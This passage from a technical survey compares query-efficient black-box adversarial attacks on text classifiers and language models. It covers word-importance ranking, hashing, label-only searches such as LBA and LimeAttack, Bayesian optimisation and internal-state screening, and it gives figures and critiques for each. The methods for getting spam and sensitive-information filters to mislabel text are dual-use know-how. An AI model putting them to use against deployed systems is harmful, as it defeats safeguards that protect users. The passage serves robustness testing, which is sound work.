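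BinarySelect often finds a different word from deletion ranking. In 583 of those reviews, deletion ranking's most important word was missing from BinarySelect's top ten. One possible reason is that a half containing both praise and criticism can seem unimportant because their effects cancel out. In attacks on BERT with Yelp reviews and at most 15 changed words, BinarySelect reduced the average number of queries from 222 to 150, but left BERT's accuracy at 52.6% instead of 47.2%. In a test on film reviews with a smaller version of BERT and no limit on changed words, BinarySelect needed more queries than deletion ranking (526 compared with 407).

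Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, split the text only until the pieces are short and then delete single words. Against the smaller BERT, their best version cut the average number of queries from 425 to 362 with almost no drop in the success rate. The savings against Llama 3 were small, with one version using 415 queries instead of 430 and both methods succeeding on 98% of reviews.

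### Grouping similar substitutes by hashing

Deleting a word shows that the model relies on it, but not whether any permitted substitute will have an effect. Testing every substitute for every word would answer that at a high cost. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, reduce the cost by testing only one substitute from each group of similar ones. For each word in the base input, the method works as follows:

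1. A program on the tester's machine inserts each permitted substitute in turn, and an embedding model converts each resulting text into a vector u.
2. The program draws five random vectors r. For each one it records a 1 if the dot product r · u is zero or more, and a 0 otherwise. These five digits are the text's hash.
3. Texts with the same hash go into the same bucket.
4. The tester sends one random text from each bucket to the target model and records the largest drop in the correct label's probability, Pᵢ.

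If ten substitutes fall into three buckets, the word costs three queries instead of ten.

The hash works because each random vector divides the space in two, and vectors that point in similar directions usually land on the same side. Two vectors at an angle θ (in radians) get the same digit with probability 1 − θ/π. At 18 degrees, this is 0.9 for each digit and 0.9⁵ = 59% for all five. To improve the odds, the program repeats the hashing 15 times with new random vectors and keeps the round with the fewest buckets. Because the method uses only that round, it can still separate similar texts. The probability that two texts at 18 degrees share a bucket in none of the 15 rounds is below two in a million, but this figure would reflect the method's reliability only if a match in any round counted.

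The method also assumes that texts with similar embeddings affect the target model similarly. Frias's tests show that this assumption can fail, because reversed instructions had nearly the same embeddings as the originals.

The ranking also uses attention, a mechanism by which a neural network gives some words more weight than others. The tester trains a small network on similar data, such as restaurant reviews for an attack on a film-review classifier. One pass through this network gives every word a weight αᵢ without querying the target. A word's final importance is αᵢ × Pᵢ. The search substitutes words in order of importance and stops at the first text that flips the label.

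Maheshwary and colleagues report that their attack uses 75% fewer queries on average than earlier attacks. That average covers four very different earlier attacks, as the results for BERT on film reviews show. One of them, PWWS, tests every substitute for every word before setting the order of replacement. Each comparison uses the earlier attack's search space, so the new attack's query count varies between comparisons.

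| Competitor | Competitor's queries | Hashing and attention | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 81,351 | 737 | 99% |
| Genetic | 7,945 | 379 | 95% |
| PWWS | 1,584 | 563 | 64% |
| TextFooler | 1,130 | 750 | 34% |

Success rates were at most 1.6 percentage points lower than the competitor's and higher than genetic search's. Query savings over TextFooler ranged from 12% to 39% across the datasets and models, so a tester who already uses word ranking should expect savings in that range, not 75%.

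The researchers also removed the two ingredients one at a time, using the PWWS search space. On film reviews, attention alone took 851 queries, hashing alone took 695 and the combination took 563. Random order took only 508, but it had a lower success rate than the combination (90.5% against 96.4%) and changed more of the words (13.3% against 7.5%).

### Reusing answers from earlier texts

A tester who attacks a thousand reviews will often try the same substitutions again. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the earlier results to skip substitutes that have rarely helped. It ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does, and reduces queries in the substitution step.

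The search keeps a table of past results. For example, whenever it replaces "terrible" with "horrific" in a negative review, it records how far the probability of "negative" fell. The first time a word comes up, the search tries all its substitutes. For a word already in the table, it sorts the substitutes by their average past drop and picks a benchmark 30% of the way down the list, such as the third of ten. It then sends the model only the substitutes that have done significantly better than the benchmark.

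"Significantly" here refers to Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two sets of results vary equally:

t = (m_c − m_b) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_b²/n_b)

For the candidate c and the benchmark b, m is the average past drop, s² is the variance of the drops and n is the number of records. Suppose the candidate and the benchmark each have eight records, the standard deviation of the drops is 0.10 for both, and the benchmark's average drop is 0.12. A candidate with an average drop of 0.20 has t = 0.08/0.05 = 1.6. BufferSearch allows a 30% false alarm rate, which sets the threshold at about 0.54, so it sends this candidate to the target model. A candidate with an average drop of 0.14 has t = 0.4, so BufferSearch skips it.

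A 30% false alarm rate is acceptable here because a false alarm adds only one unnecessary query, though the same rate would be far too high for a claim about a model. Wrongly skipping a useful substitute can have a longer effect. A skipped substitute gets no new records, so a few unlucky early results can keep it out of later searches.

Across three datasets and three models, BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average. Against BERT on film reviews of about 215 words, it used 502 queries instead of 694, and BERT's accuracy after the attack was almost the same (11.7% compared with 11.2%). Some of the successes may not be real failures, because substitutes only had to meet a similarity threshold of 0.5. Human judges labelled 72.3% of a sample of original short reviews correctly, but only 65.2% of the altered versions.

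The reduction in queries depends on having many similar texts. With a single base input, there is no history to use, and the search needs about as many queries as TextFooler. Once the table covered 1,000 texts, extending it to 10,000 improved the results only slightly.

The more recent *RL-ATTACK* (2026) moves more of the work off the target model by training its attacker on models that run offline and need little compute. It counts only the queries it then sends to the target for each text.

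## Searching for a failure when the model returns only a label

A tester who sees only the label cannot measure the gradual progress that the searches above depend on. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that deleting one word hardly ever changes the label, so word ranking gives almost every word an importance of zero. Choosing a substitute is just as hard, because the tester cannot rank the synonyms that fail to change the label.

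Most label-only attacks therefore change many words until the label flips, then undo as many of the changes as they can while keeping the label wrong. Each query in the second stage shows whether the model still fails without a particular change.

### Restoring words one at a time

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) introduced this approach for text. The method picks 30% of the words at random and replaces them one by one with random near-synonyms of the same part of speech. It stops as soon as the label changes, and the attack fails if the label never changes. The table uses invented answers to show how the search might go for the restaurant review used earlier.

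| Query | Text sent | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service was slow but the food was superb. | Positive |
| 2 | The service was sluggish but the food was superb. | Positive |
| 3 | The service was sluggish but the grub was superb. | Positive |
| 4 | The service was sluggish but the grub was excellent. | Negative |
| 5 | The service was slow but the grub was excellent. | Negative |
| 6 | The service was sluggish but the food was excellent. | Negative |
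| 7 | The service was slow but the food was excellent. | Negative |

Queries 5 and 6 each restore one word, and the wrong label stays both times. Restoring "superb" would reproduce the text of query 3, so the tester already knows the label would revert. An embedding model on the tester's machine ranks the two safe restorations by how similar they make the text to the original. The search applies them in that order until the label reverts. Here query 7 applies both and the wrong label stays, which leaves one changed word. If query 7 had returned "positive", one of the other two changes would have had to stay.

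If the starting input has m changed words and the tester keeps a record of earlier answers, this procedure takes at most 3m − 2 queries. In a 20-word review, the random start changes at most six words, so the limit is 16 queries.

### Genetic search, gradients and directions

The words that remain changed are often poor synonyms, so the attacks next look for better ones. Because they cannot measure how close a text is to a failure, they look for the text most similar to the base input among those that the model still gets wrong.

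Maheshwary and colleagues used genetic search for this, with a population of 30 texts and up to 100 rounds. In attacks on BERT with long film reviews, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring original words reduced this to 6.0%, and genetic search reduced it to 3.1%. Most of the improvement came from the restoring step, which needs far fewer queries than genetic search.

*TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) saves queries by working on a single text instead of a population. It represents each substitution as a vector, the embedding of the new word minus that of the old one. It shifts these vectors slightly in a random direction, converts the result back into words and checks whether the text has become more similar to the base input. If so, it moves them further in that direction, and if not, it moves them in the opposite direction.

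According to Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *LeapAttack*, random directions lead to only some of the available synonyms. LeapAttack therefore samples k real synonyms for each changed word and queries the model with each one. It records μ = +1 if the wrong label stays and μ = −1 if the correct one returns, and estimates a gradient:

g = (1/(k − 1)) Σₗ (μₗ − μ̄) dₗ

Here dₗ is the vector from the current word to synonym l, and μ̄ is the average of the μ values. If three of four synonyms keep the wrong label, μ̄ is 0.5, so each of the three gets a weight of 0.5 and the fourth gets −1.5. The search then picks the synonym whose direction from the current word is closest to g. If all four queries return the same label, every weight is zero, so the queries give no direction.

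*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of these queries by estimating the direction from similarity, which a program can compute locally. The method queries the model with five random synonyms for a changed word and keeps the most similar one that preserves the wrong label. It then compares that synonym with five of its own synonyms, without querying, to find the direction in which similarity rises. Finally, it queries the model to find a substitute in that direction that keeps the wrong label.

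With 1,000 queries per text, HQA-Attack changed 11.1% of the words in short film reviews, compared with 11.9% for TextHoaxer, 14.5% for genetic search and 14.6% for LeapAttack. Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial text-analysis APIs from Google and Alibaba, using 100 reviews and 350 queries per review. HQA-Attack's texts were more similar to the originals than TextHoaxer's, but the two methods changed nearly the same share of words (7.12% and 7.18% on Google's API).

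In these comparisons, every method uses the same random start. If that start flips the label, the attack has succeeded, and later steps only make the change smaller. All the methods therefore have the same success rate, as Ye, Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and a better method finds the same failures with smaller changes to the text.

### Recovering word importance from labels

LimeAttack starts from the base input, as TextFooler does, and recovers a word ranking from labels alone. It hides several words at once, which flips the label more often than deleting one. For a text of n words, it sends n versions with random words masked and fits a linear model to the answers:

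g(x) = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked. Fitting pushes g toward 1 when the target model returns the correct label and toward 0 when it does not, with more weight on versions closer to the original. If the label usually flips when "superb" is masked and rarely flips otherwise, "superb" gets a large coefficient θᵢ, which serves as its importance.

A 20-word review yields only 20 labels for 21 coefficients, so the ranking is rough but still useful. With up to 1,000 queries per review, LimeAttack succeeded on 39.3% of short film reviews, compared with 30.1% when it chose words in random order. The average number of queries was almost the same (153 and 157).

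After ranking the words, LimeAttack runs a beam search with ten texts per round. Because labels do not show which of these texts is closest to a failure, the search keeps some of the most similar texts, some of the least similar and some random ones. Keeping only the most similar texts lowered the success rate to 35.8%.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, so methods can have different success rates even if they share a random start. With 100 queries per review, LimeAttack succeeded against BERT on 29.2% of short film reviews, compared with 26.5% to 27.0% for four methods that work backwards.

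### How LBA chooses its queries

*LBA*, short for "low-query budget hard-label attack", returns to the backward approach. In Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, the complaint about earlier methods is that they settle one position and move on, which can rule out good combinations of changes. Their method keeps revising the same positions:

1. Make a random start and restore some words, as in the earlier methods. The positions that still differ from the base input are the ones the search may change.
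2. Pick one of these positions at random and insert a random synonym. The sampling is with replacement, so the search can pick the same position again later.
3. Compute an acceptance rate α for the new text on the tester's own machine.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and a fixed limit β. If α is larger, send the text to the target model. Otherwise, discard it and return to step 2.
5. If the model returns a wrong label, restore more original words where possible and record which positions were involved.

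The acceptance rate depends on a target function, π, which is meant to be high for texts that both fool the model and read well:

π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′)

The first factor estimates how likely the latest change is to produce a wrong label:

A(x′) = exp(fⱼ) / Σₜ exp(fₜ)

Here j is the position just changed, and fⱼ is the number of label flips so far that involved that position. Because of the exponential in A, a position with three more flips than another gets about 20 times its weight, so a few lucky early results can steer the whole search.

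The second factor measures text quality:

Q = 0.25S + 0.50C + 0.15G + 0.10P

S is the embedding similarity to the base input, and C is the reduction in the share of changed words since the random start. G is 1 if the new text has no more grammatical errors than the current one, and 0 otherwise. P compares perplexities, where x is the base input and x₀′ the starting text:

P = min(2, (ppl(x′) − ppl(x)) / (ppl(x₀′) − ppl(x)))

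As printed, P rises as the text becomes less fluent, yet P has a positive weight in Q. Either the formula contains a sign error or this term works against its purpose.

The search then compares the new text x′ with the current text x*:

α = min(1, π(x′) g(x* | x′) / (π(x*) g(x′ | x*)))

Suppose the current text has A = 0.4 and Q = 0.60, the new one has A = 0.2 and Q = 0.75, and the g terms cancel. Then α = 0.15/0.24 = 0.625. With β = 1, the search sends the new text to the model 62.5% of the time. This randomness lets the search try some texts that look worse than the current one.

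The rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. There, g(x′ | x*) is the probability of proposing x′ from x*. LBA proposes random words at random positions but computes g from embedding similarity, and its target function changes as flips accumulate. The usual proof of convergence to the target distribution, which Guo and colleagues appeal to, therefore does not apply to LBA, and in practice the method works as a randomised filter.

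The filter saves queries because α depends only on past answers and on programs that run locally: an embedding model, a grammar checker and GPT-2 for perplexity. Rejecting a text therefore takes some computation but no query. The filter still accepts many texts that the model labels correctly. In a test on short film reviews, 28.8% of the accepted texts produced a wrong label, compared with 21.8% when the target function contained only the quality factor.

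### Results with 50 to 1,000 queries

Guo and colleagues used 500 texts from each of four datasets and set three query budgets for each, from 50, 100 and 150 for the shortest texts to 400, 700 and 1,000 for the longest. The budgets include the queries for the random start. The table gives the results against BERT at the smallest budget for each dataset. TextHoaxer was the next best label-only method on all four datasets.

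| Texts | Average words | Queries | Success rate, all label-only methods | Words changed, TextHoaxer | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 50 | 90.7% | 21.56% | 14.03% |
| News | 43 | 100 | 78.0% | 25.42% | 14.30% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 200 | 97.1% | 17.22% | 8.15% |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 400 | 87.3% | 14.14% | 4.21% |

For a Yelp review of average length, this means changing about 12 words instead of 26. On all four datasets, LBA changed fewer words with its smallest query budget than any other label-only method did with the largest, which was two and a half to three times as big. LBA's advantage shrinks on short texts as the budget grows. With 150 queries per short film review, LBA changed 12.1% of the words and HQA-Attack changed 14.4%, and the altered reviews had almost the same average similarity to the originals.

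The label-only attacks also succeeded far more often than TextFooler, which had access to scores but succeeded on only 13.7% of short film reviews with 50 queries. The label-only attacks have a larger search space because their random start checks only the word class of substitutes and skips TextFooler's similarity checks, so the result does not mean that labels are more useful than scores.

### Llama 2, Vicuna and a GPT-4o model

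Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on three larger language models with the same smallest budgets of 50 queries per short film review and 200 per Yelp review. None of the three models is current. The paper calls the third GPT-4o but gives its full name as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20". Since "tts" normally means text-to-speech, it is unclear which model produced the labels.

| Model | Texts | Success rate, all methods | Words changed, next best | Words changed, LBA |
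|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Short film reviews | 89.6% | 21.03% | 14.88% |
| Llama 2 7B | Yelp reviews | 63.1% | 27.86% | 12.94% |
| Vicuna 7B | Short film reviews | 96.6% | 14.77% | 11.37% |
| Vicuna 7B | Yelp reviews | 74.7% | 22.96% | 9.76% |
| GPT-4o family | Short film reviews | 71.7% | 31.77% | 19.78% |
| GPT-4o family | Yelp reviews | 50.7% | 31.35% | 22.31% |

LBA again changed the fewest words. But against the GPT-4o model it still changed more than a fifth of each Yelp review on average.

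Random variation is a particular problem for label-only attacks on these models. The search restores words until the label is about to revert, so it tends to end with a text for which two labels are almost equally likely. Guo and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 for Llama 2 and Vicuna. At that setting, if the raw scores of two labels differ by 0.1, the model returns the less likely one 27% of the time. The wrong label can therefore appear by chance after a word is restored, and the final text may not produce it again. The paper doesn't describe any repeated queries, although repeating each final text a few times would add little to a budget of 200 queries.

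### Whether the meaning survived

The LBA paper's own human test provides the strongest evidence against the claim that these attacks preserve meaning. Ten volunteers labelled 50 attacked reviews per method from the attacks on BERT, with 100 queries for short reviews and 700 for long ones. Their average accuracy on the short reviews ranged from 62.8% for genetic search to 70.4% for LBA, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of BERT's changed labels may therefore have been correct.

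The volunteers in the LBA test did not label the original reviews, so some of their errors may reflect reviews that were ambiguous from the start. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues included the originals in their test on short film reviews. Human accuracy fell 4.5 percentage points, from 81.2% on the originals to 76.7% on LimeAttack's versions. LBA's lead over the next best method, LeapAttack, was 2.9 points, or about one and a half reviews out of 50.

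A larger query budget may reduce the damage. Liu and colleagues ran a similar human test after attacks with 1,000 queries. Accuracy on short film reviews was 82.6% for genetic search and 87.4% for HQA-Attack, compared with 62.8% and 65.2% for the same two methods in the LBA test. The studies used different volunteers and samples, so the budget may not explain the whole difference.

Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the texts from the smallest budgets, and this time they included the originals.

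| Texts | Original texts | LBA's versions | Versions GPT-4o "fully understood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| News | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| Long film reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

GPT-4o's accuracy, given in the first two columns of percentages, fell by 25 points on short film reviews but by less than four on the other texts. Longer texts repeat their main point, so a few bad substitutions are less likely to hide it. Human accuracy on LBA's long film reviews was also high, at 90.6%. The last column shows that the wording got worse even where the label remained recognisable. On short film reviews, LBA had no real advantage over TextHoaxer, as GPT-4o's accuracy on TextHoaxer's versions was 66.1%.

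The paper's sample texts include some bad substitutions. In a restaurant review that fooled Llama 2, LBA replaced "notch" in "top notch" with "buttocks". LeapAttack's version of the same review replaced "Mexican" with an ethnic slur, which could justify labeling the review negative.

### Missing comparisons and newer models

LBA's comparison leaves out LimeAttack, the main alternative to working backwards, and *TextHacker* (2022), which also learns word importance from earlier label flips. Without a comparison to TextHacker, it is hard to tell how much of LBA's advantage comes from its sampling method and how much from the older idea of counting flips.

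The *PivotAttack* paper (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes both methods but not LBA. Like LimeAttack, PivotAttack starts from the base input. It looks for a small set of words that should preserve the label at least 85% of the time when it keeps them and randomly masks others. It then replaces these words with synonyms. Finding the set can use up to 80 of the 100 queries.

The method builds the set one word at a time with a bandit algorithm, which spends more queries on the candidates that are hardest to separate. The algorithm guarantees that the chosen candidate's score is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. But Liang and colleagues set ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.85, so a score between 0 and 1 is only guaranteed to be within 0.9 of the best with a probability of at least 15%. This is almost no guarantee, so the evidence for the method is experimental. Choosing the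 set at random lowered the success rate on short film reviews from 50.6% to 46% against an older type of network, so the careful choice of words contributed only a small part of the total.

With 100 queries against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of short film reviews, LimeAttack on 40.1% and TextHacker on 38.5%. On Yelp reviews, no method exceeded 9.7%. The LBA paper reports 97.1% on Yelp with 200 queries. The budgets differ, but much of the gap probably comes from Liang and colleagues' limit on the share of words an attack may change. Nobody has published LBA's success rate under such a limit.

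Liang and colleagues also tested two small models from more recent families, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. When sorting questions into ten topics, Qwen2.5 labelled only 23.7% of the original questions correctly. Its correct answers were therefore probably fragile, and PivotAttack's success rate against it was 93.5%. After further training on the task, the model's accuracy rose to 64.0% and PivotAttack's success rate fell to 46.2%. On Yelp reviews, the trained model had 98.3% accuracy, and PivotAttack's success rate was 3.9%.

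None of these papers tests a current leading model. Repeating the Yelp experiment with 500 reviews and a limit of 200 queries per review would take up to 100,000 queries per method. At the 2.7 cents per query calculated earlier for GPT-6 Astra, that would cost up to $2,700.

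## Screening variants before sending them to the model

Generating perturbed texts requires no queries, so much of the possible reduction in queries comes from choosing which texts to send. Hashing, tables of past results and LBA's acceptance rule all drop some candidates on the tester's own machine. With screening, the tester also predicts which candidates are most likely to make the target model fail and sends only those.

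The usual measure of success is enrichment, the failure rate among the chosen texts divided by the rate among random ones:

enrichment = p_screened / p_random

If a share p of variants fail, a tester needs 1/p queries per failure on average. Suppose 2% of random variants fail and 20% of those selected by screening do. The enrichment, or ratio of the two rates, is 10, and the average number of queries per failure falls from 50 to 5. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the tester needs 14 queries instead of 149.

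Some predictors have to be trained on answers from the target model. If training takes 4,500 queries, the tester in this example breaks even only at the hundredth failure. Enrichment can also be spurious, because a predictor that favours rewrites with a changed meaning will raise the failure rate without finding real faults. Both groups of texts therefore have to pass the same validity checks.

### Bayesian optimisation

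Bayesian optimisation trains its predictor during the search. It fits a cheap statistical model to the answers so far, uses that model to choose the next query, and refits it when the answer arrives. Researchers had already attacked image classifiers this way when Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, extended the method to texts and protein sequences. It needs score access, because the quantity it predicts is the lead of the best wrong label over the correct one:

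g(x′) = (highest raw score of a wrong label) − (raw score of the correct label)

The target model fails once g reaches zero. At temperature 1, the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities gives the same number.

**Fitting the model.** The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which gives every unqueried text an expected value of g and a standard deviation. It assumes that similar texts have similar values, and it measures similarity with a function called a kernel:

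K(a, b) = σ² Πᵢ exp(−dᵢ / βᵢ)

Here σ² is the variance of g before any queries, and dᵢ is 1 if texts a and b have different words at position i and 0 if they have the same word. A small βᵢ means that changing word i matters a great deal. The program estimates the β values from the answers, so its view of which words matter changes during the search, whereas TextFooler ranks the words only once. For a new text x′, the predictions are

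mean = μ + k K⁻¹ (y − μ)

variance = σ² − k K⁻¹ kᵀ

where μ is the expected value before any queries, y lists the answers so far, k holds the kernel values between x′ and the queried texts, and K holds those among the queried texts. If the answers are noisy, the program adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

**Choosing the next query.** The search favours the text with the highest expected improvement over the best value so far, g*:

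EI(x′) = E[max(g(x′) − g*, 0)]

Suppose μ is −2, σ is 1, and the tester has queried one text, with g = −1. Two candidates each differ from it in one word:

| Position of the changed word | Kernel value | Expected g | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 (matters little) | 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.43 | 0.126 |
| β = 1 (matters more) | 0.37 | −1.63 | 0.93 | 0.137 |

The search prefers the second candidate despite its lower expected value, because the greater uncertainty leaves more room for a large rise.

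If the answer is g = −0.4, it becomes the new g*. The program adds the answer to the history, refits the model and chooses again.

Long texts are hard to search because the number of queries needed to cover the search space grows exponentially with the number of words, and the time to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of answers. Lee and colleagues therefore divide the text into blocks of consecutive words and search one block at a time. For each block, they fit the model to a limited set of past answers, chosen to differ from each other as much as possible. After the first failure, they search again for a failing text with fewer changed words.

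The table gives their results against BERT. Each comparison uses the competitor's search space, and the query counts include unsuccessful attacks.

| Texts | Competitor | Competitor: success | Competitor: queries | Bayesian: success | Bayesian: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | PWWS | 57.1% | 367 | 77.4% | 217 |
| News | TextFooler | 84.7% | 346 | 96.0% | 154 |
| News | Particle swarm | 67.2% | 65,860 | 70.8% | 5,176 |
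| Yelp reviews | TextFooler | 93.5% | 461 | 99.8% | 319 |
| Long film reviews | Hashing and attention | 96.3% | 557 | 98.9% | 372 |

The second search accounts for some of the queries. Without it, the attack in the first row took 124 queries instead of 217, with the same success rate. On short film reviews, the count fell from 94 to 25. A tester who only wants to know whether a failure exists can skip the second search.

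### When the fitted model misleads

The kernel records only whether two words differ, so "excellent" and "edible" are equally far from "superb". If the first few substitutes at a position have no effect, the program may estimate a large β there and predict with high confidence that the remaining substitutes will have no effect either. Early estimates are especially unreliable, since a 150-word review has 150 β values and the search may have only a few dozen answers to estimate them from. Working in blocks can also miss a failure that requires changes in two distant parts of the text.

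Under label-only access, the program has almost nothing to fit before the first failure. Random variation can also mislead the search, which compares new candidates with the best value so far. If that value was high by luck, good candidates look worse than they are.

Using perhaps a tenth of the query budget on random candidates gives some protection against all of these errors. It also provides the failure rate among random candidates, which the tester needs to calculate the enrichment.

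### Learning from a substitute model

A tester can run a substitute model on their own machine and query it freely in place of the target. The results apply to the target to the extent that the two models have the same weaknesses.

In *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) used a substitute model to avoid TextFooler's deletion queries. They built on an earlier attack, Explain2Attack, which trains two small networks together on a related dataset. The first selects a few words from each text, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. This teaches the first network which words matter, and the attack uses its ranking of words against the target model.

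Hossam and colleagues then trained the networks to reproduce the target's probabilities instead of the dataset's labels. The average number of queries per attack fell in three of four tests, for example from 403 to 346 on film reviews. In the fourth it rose from 440 to 653, which suggests that the learned ranking put the wrong words first.

These averages leave out the queries used for training. In a second experiment, training the networks on the target's answers to 5,000 texts saved at most 20 queries per attack, and in two of the four tests it slightly increased the number of queries. Even in the best case, the tester would have to attack about 250 texts to save as many queries as the training used.

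### Writing the attack without any feedback

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) generates text without querying the target. It adds a classifier with about 1,000 trainable parameters to GPT-2 and trains the classifier on a different dataset for the same task as the target's. It then keeps the first half of an input and has GPT-2 write a new second half. At each token, the classifier's gradients push GPT-2's internal state towards text that the classifier would mislabel. The method produces one text per input and tries it once on the target.

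The table shows results for four datasets. The competitors could make up to ten queries per text. The last column is 1 divided by Q-faker's success rate.

| Dataset | Task | Best competitor | Q-faker | Texts sent per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDENCE | Sensitive information | 4.1% | 54.6% | 1.8 |
| FAS | Sensitive information | 10.0% | 43.3% | 2.3 |
| Assassin | Spam | 1.1% | 5.1% | 20 |
| Enron | Spam | 0.2% | 0.7% | 143 |

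The method is "query-free" only in how it writes its texts. A tester still has to send each one to the model to learn whether it worked. The ten-query limit also put the competing methods at a disadvantage, because deletion ranking alone can use all ten. TextFooler succeeded on none of the texts in these four datasets, but that doesn't show how it would compare under a higher query limit.

Without feedback, the method cannot try something else after a failed attempt or restore words that did not need to change. The tester also cannot tell in advance whether a task will resemble EDENCE or Enron.

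Some of the 54.6% counted as successes may be cases where the target answered correctly. Replacing half of a text is a large change, and if the replaced half contained the sensitive detail, the target's label should change.

### Screening with the model's internal states

More recently, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* whether a score could pick out fragile inputs before anyone saw the model's answers. They started with 241 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B had answered correctly. A generator wrote natural rewrites, and an automatic check rejected those that changed the task. The search kept four rewrites per question. In each of three rounds, it requested up to six new versions of each rewrite and kept the four with the highest predicted risk.

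The search scored 25,691 rewrites in total. Only after fixing its selections did the researchers look at the model's answers:

| Group | Failure rate | Queries per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk controls | 2.49% | 40 |
| Starting set | 12.55% | 8.0 |
| After round 1 | 15.66% | 6.4 |
| After round 2 | 18.05% | 5.5 |
| After round 3 | 20.02% | 5.0 |

Hu and colleagues report an 8.04-fold enrichment in the final set over the controls. But they chose the controls for their low risk scores, so the figure compares the two ends of the ranking and overstates the gain over random choice. The failure rate rose by a factor of 1.6 from the starting set to the final one. Earlier in the study, 8.06% of rewrites from six published families made the same model fail. The gain over that rate would be about 2.5-fold, though the questions and kinds of rewrite differed.

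The score combines three measurements: the margin, which is the correct option's lead over the nearest wrong one on the original question; how far the rewrite shifts the model's internal state at layer 52 of 64; and how much that shift grows by layer 54. A black-box tester cannot compute the score because they cannot see the model's internal state. Even with a local copy of the model, the score would save little computation on multiple-choice questions, because a tester who has run 54 layers can run the last ten and read the answer.

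A tester with score access can measure the margin with one query per question. The margin alone separated failures from non-failures with a ROC AUC of 0.740, compared with 0.905 for the full score. All rewrites of a question share the same margin, so a tester can use it to choose which questions to perturb but not which rewrites to send. The change in length, which a tester can measure without any queries, was nearly useless, with a ROC AUC of 0.535.

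Another option is to compute the full score on an open-weight substitute and send the chosen rewrites to the target model. Hu and colleagues ran the search only on Qwen, but they compared how fragile each question was for Qwen and for Gemma 4 31B. Across 378 questions that both models originally answered correctly, the rank correlation was 0.44, so a substitute would give some guidance about which questions to test but would often be wrong about individual ones. The researchers also looked for a type of wording that made rewrites risky across questions, which an API tester could have reused, but found none.

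### Judging translations without a fixed label

When a model writes free text, the tester needs another definition of failure. For translation, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *BASFuzz*, compare the output with a human reference translation using BLEU, a measure of shared wording:

BLEU = BP × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

In BLEU, Pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for outputs that are too short. BASFuzz counts a BLEU score below 0.2 as a failure. Because BLEU can fall gradually, BASFuzz can get from the output text the kind of feedback that other searches get from probabilities. The method therefore works with text-only access if the tester has a reference translation.

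BASFuzz perturbs the instruction and the source sentence together. A multilingual dictionary supplies related words, and an embedding model on the tester's machine keeps the ten closest to each original word. The program ranks the original words by masking each in turn and measuring the effect on BLEU. It then runs a beam search that keeps between two and six texts, with the number rising as their scores vary more. Simulated annealing sometimes keeps a text that scores worse than the original input, so that the search can continue when every single change looks unhelpful. The probability of keeping such a text falls as the search goes on.

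Across three language pairs and five older models, BASFuzz succeeded on an average of 77.7% of inputs, compared with 72.4% for the next best method, MORPHEUS. It used 591 fewer queries per success and was about 36 minutes faster. It was also 160 seconds faster than ABS, an earlier beam search for classification that the same group introduced in Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2024), *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing*.

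Another test isolates the benefit of screening words with the embedding model. Without screening, attacks on Microsoft's Phi-4 took 239 to 335 queries per success, depending on the language. With it, they took 149 to 287, which is 13% to 44% fewer, and succeeded more often.

BASFuzz's definition of failure is weaker than its search because it relies on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "The buyer may terminate the contract within thirty days" and the model writes "must" instead of "may". The shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, so BLEU is 0.66 and this serious error passes. A correct translation that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores zero in the standard formula and counts as a failure. BASFuzz also allows substitutions such as "car" for "vehicle",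 which change the correct translation while the reference stays the same.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether inputs built against one model succeed against another. Inputs built against Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) succeeded against Llama 3 (70 billion) in 84% to 90% of cases, but inputs built against Llama 3 succeeded against Phi-4 in only 49% to 66%. For Czech, the inputs transferred from Phi-4 succeeded more often against Llama 3 (90.0%) than inputs built against Llama 3 itself (79.5%), possibly because the transferred set was weighted towards sentences whose translations tend to get low BLEU scores whichever model produces them.

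### Choosing tests for a conversational agent

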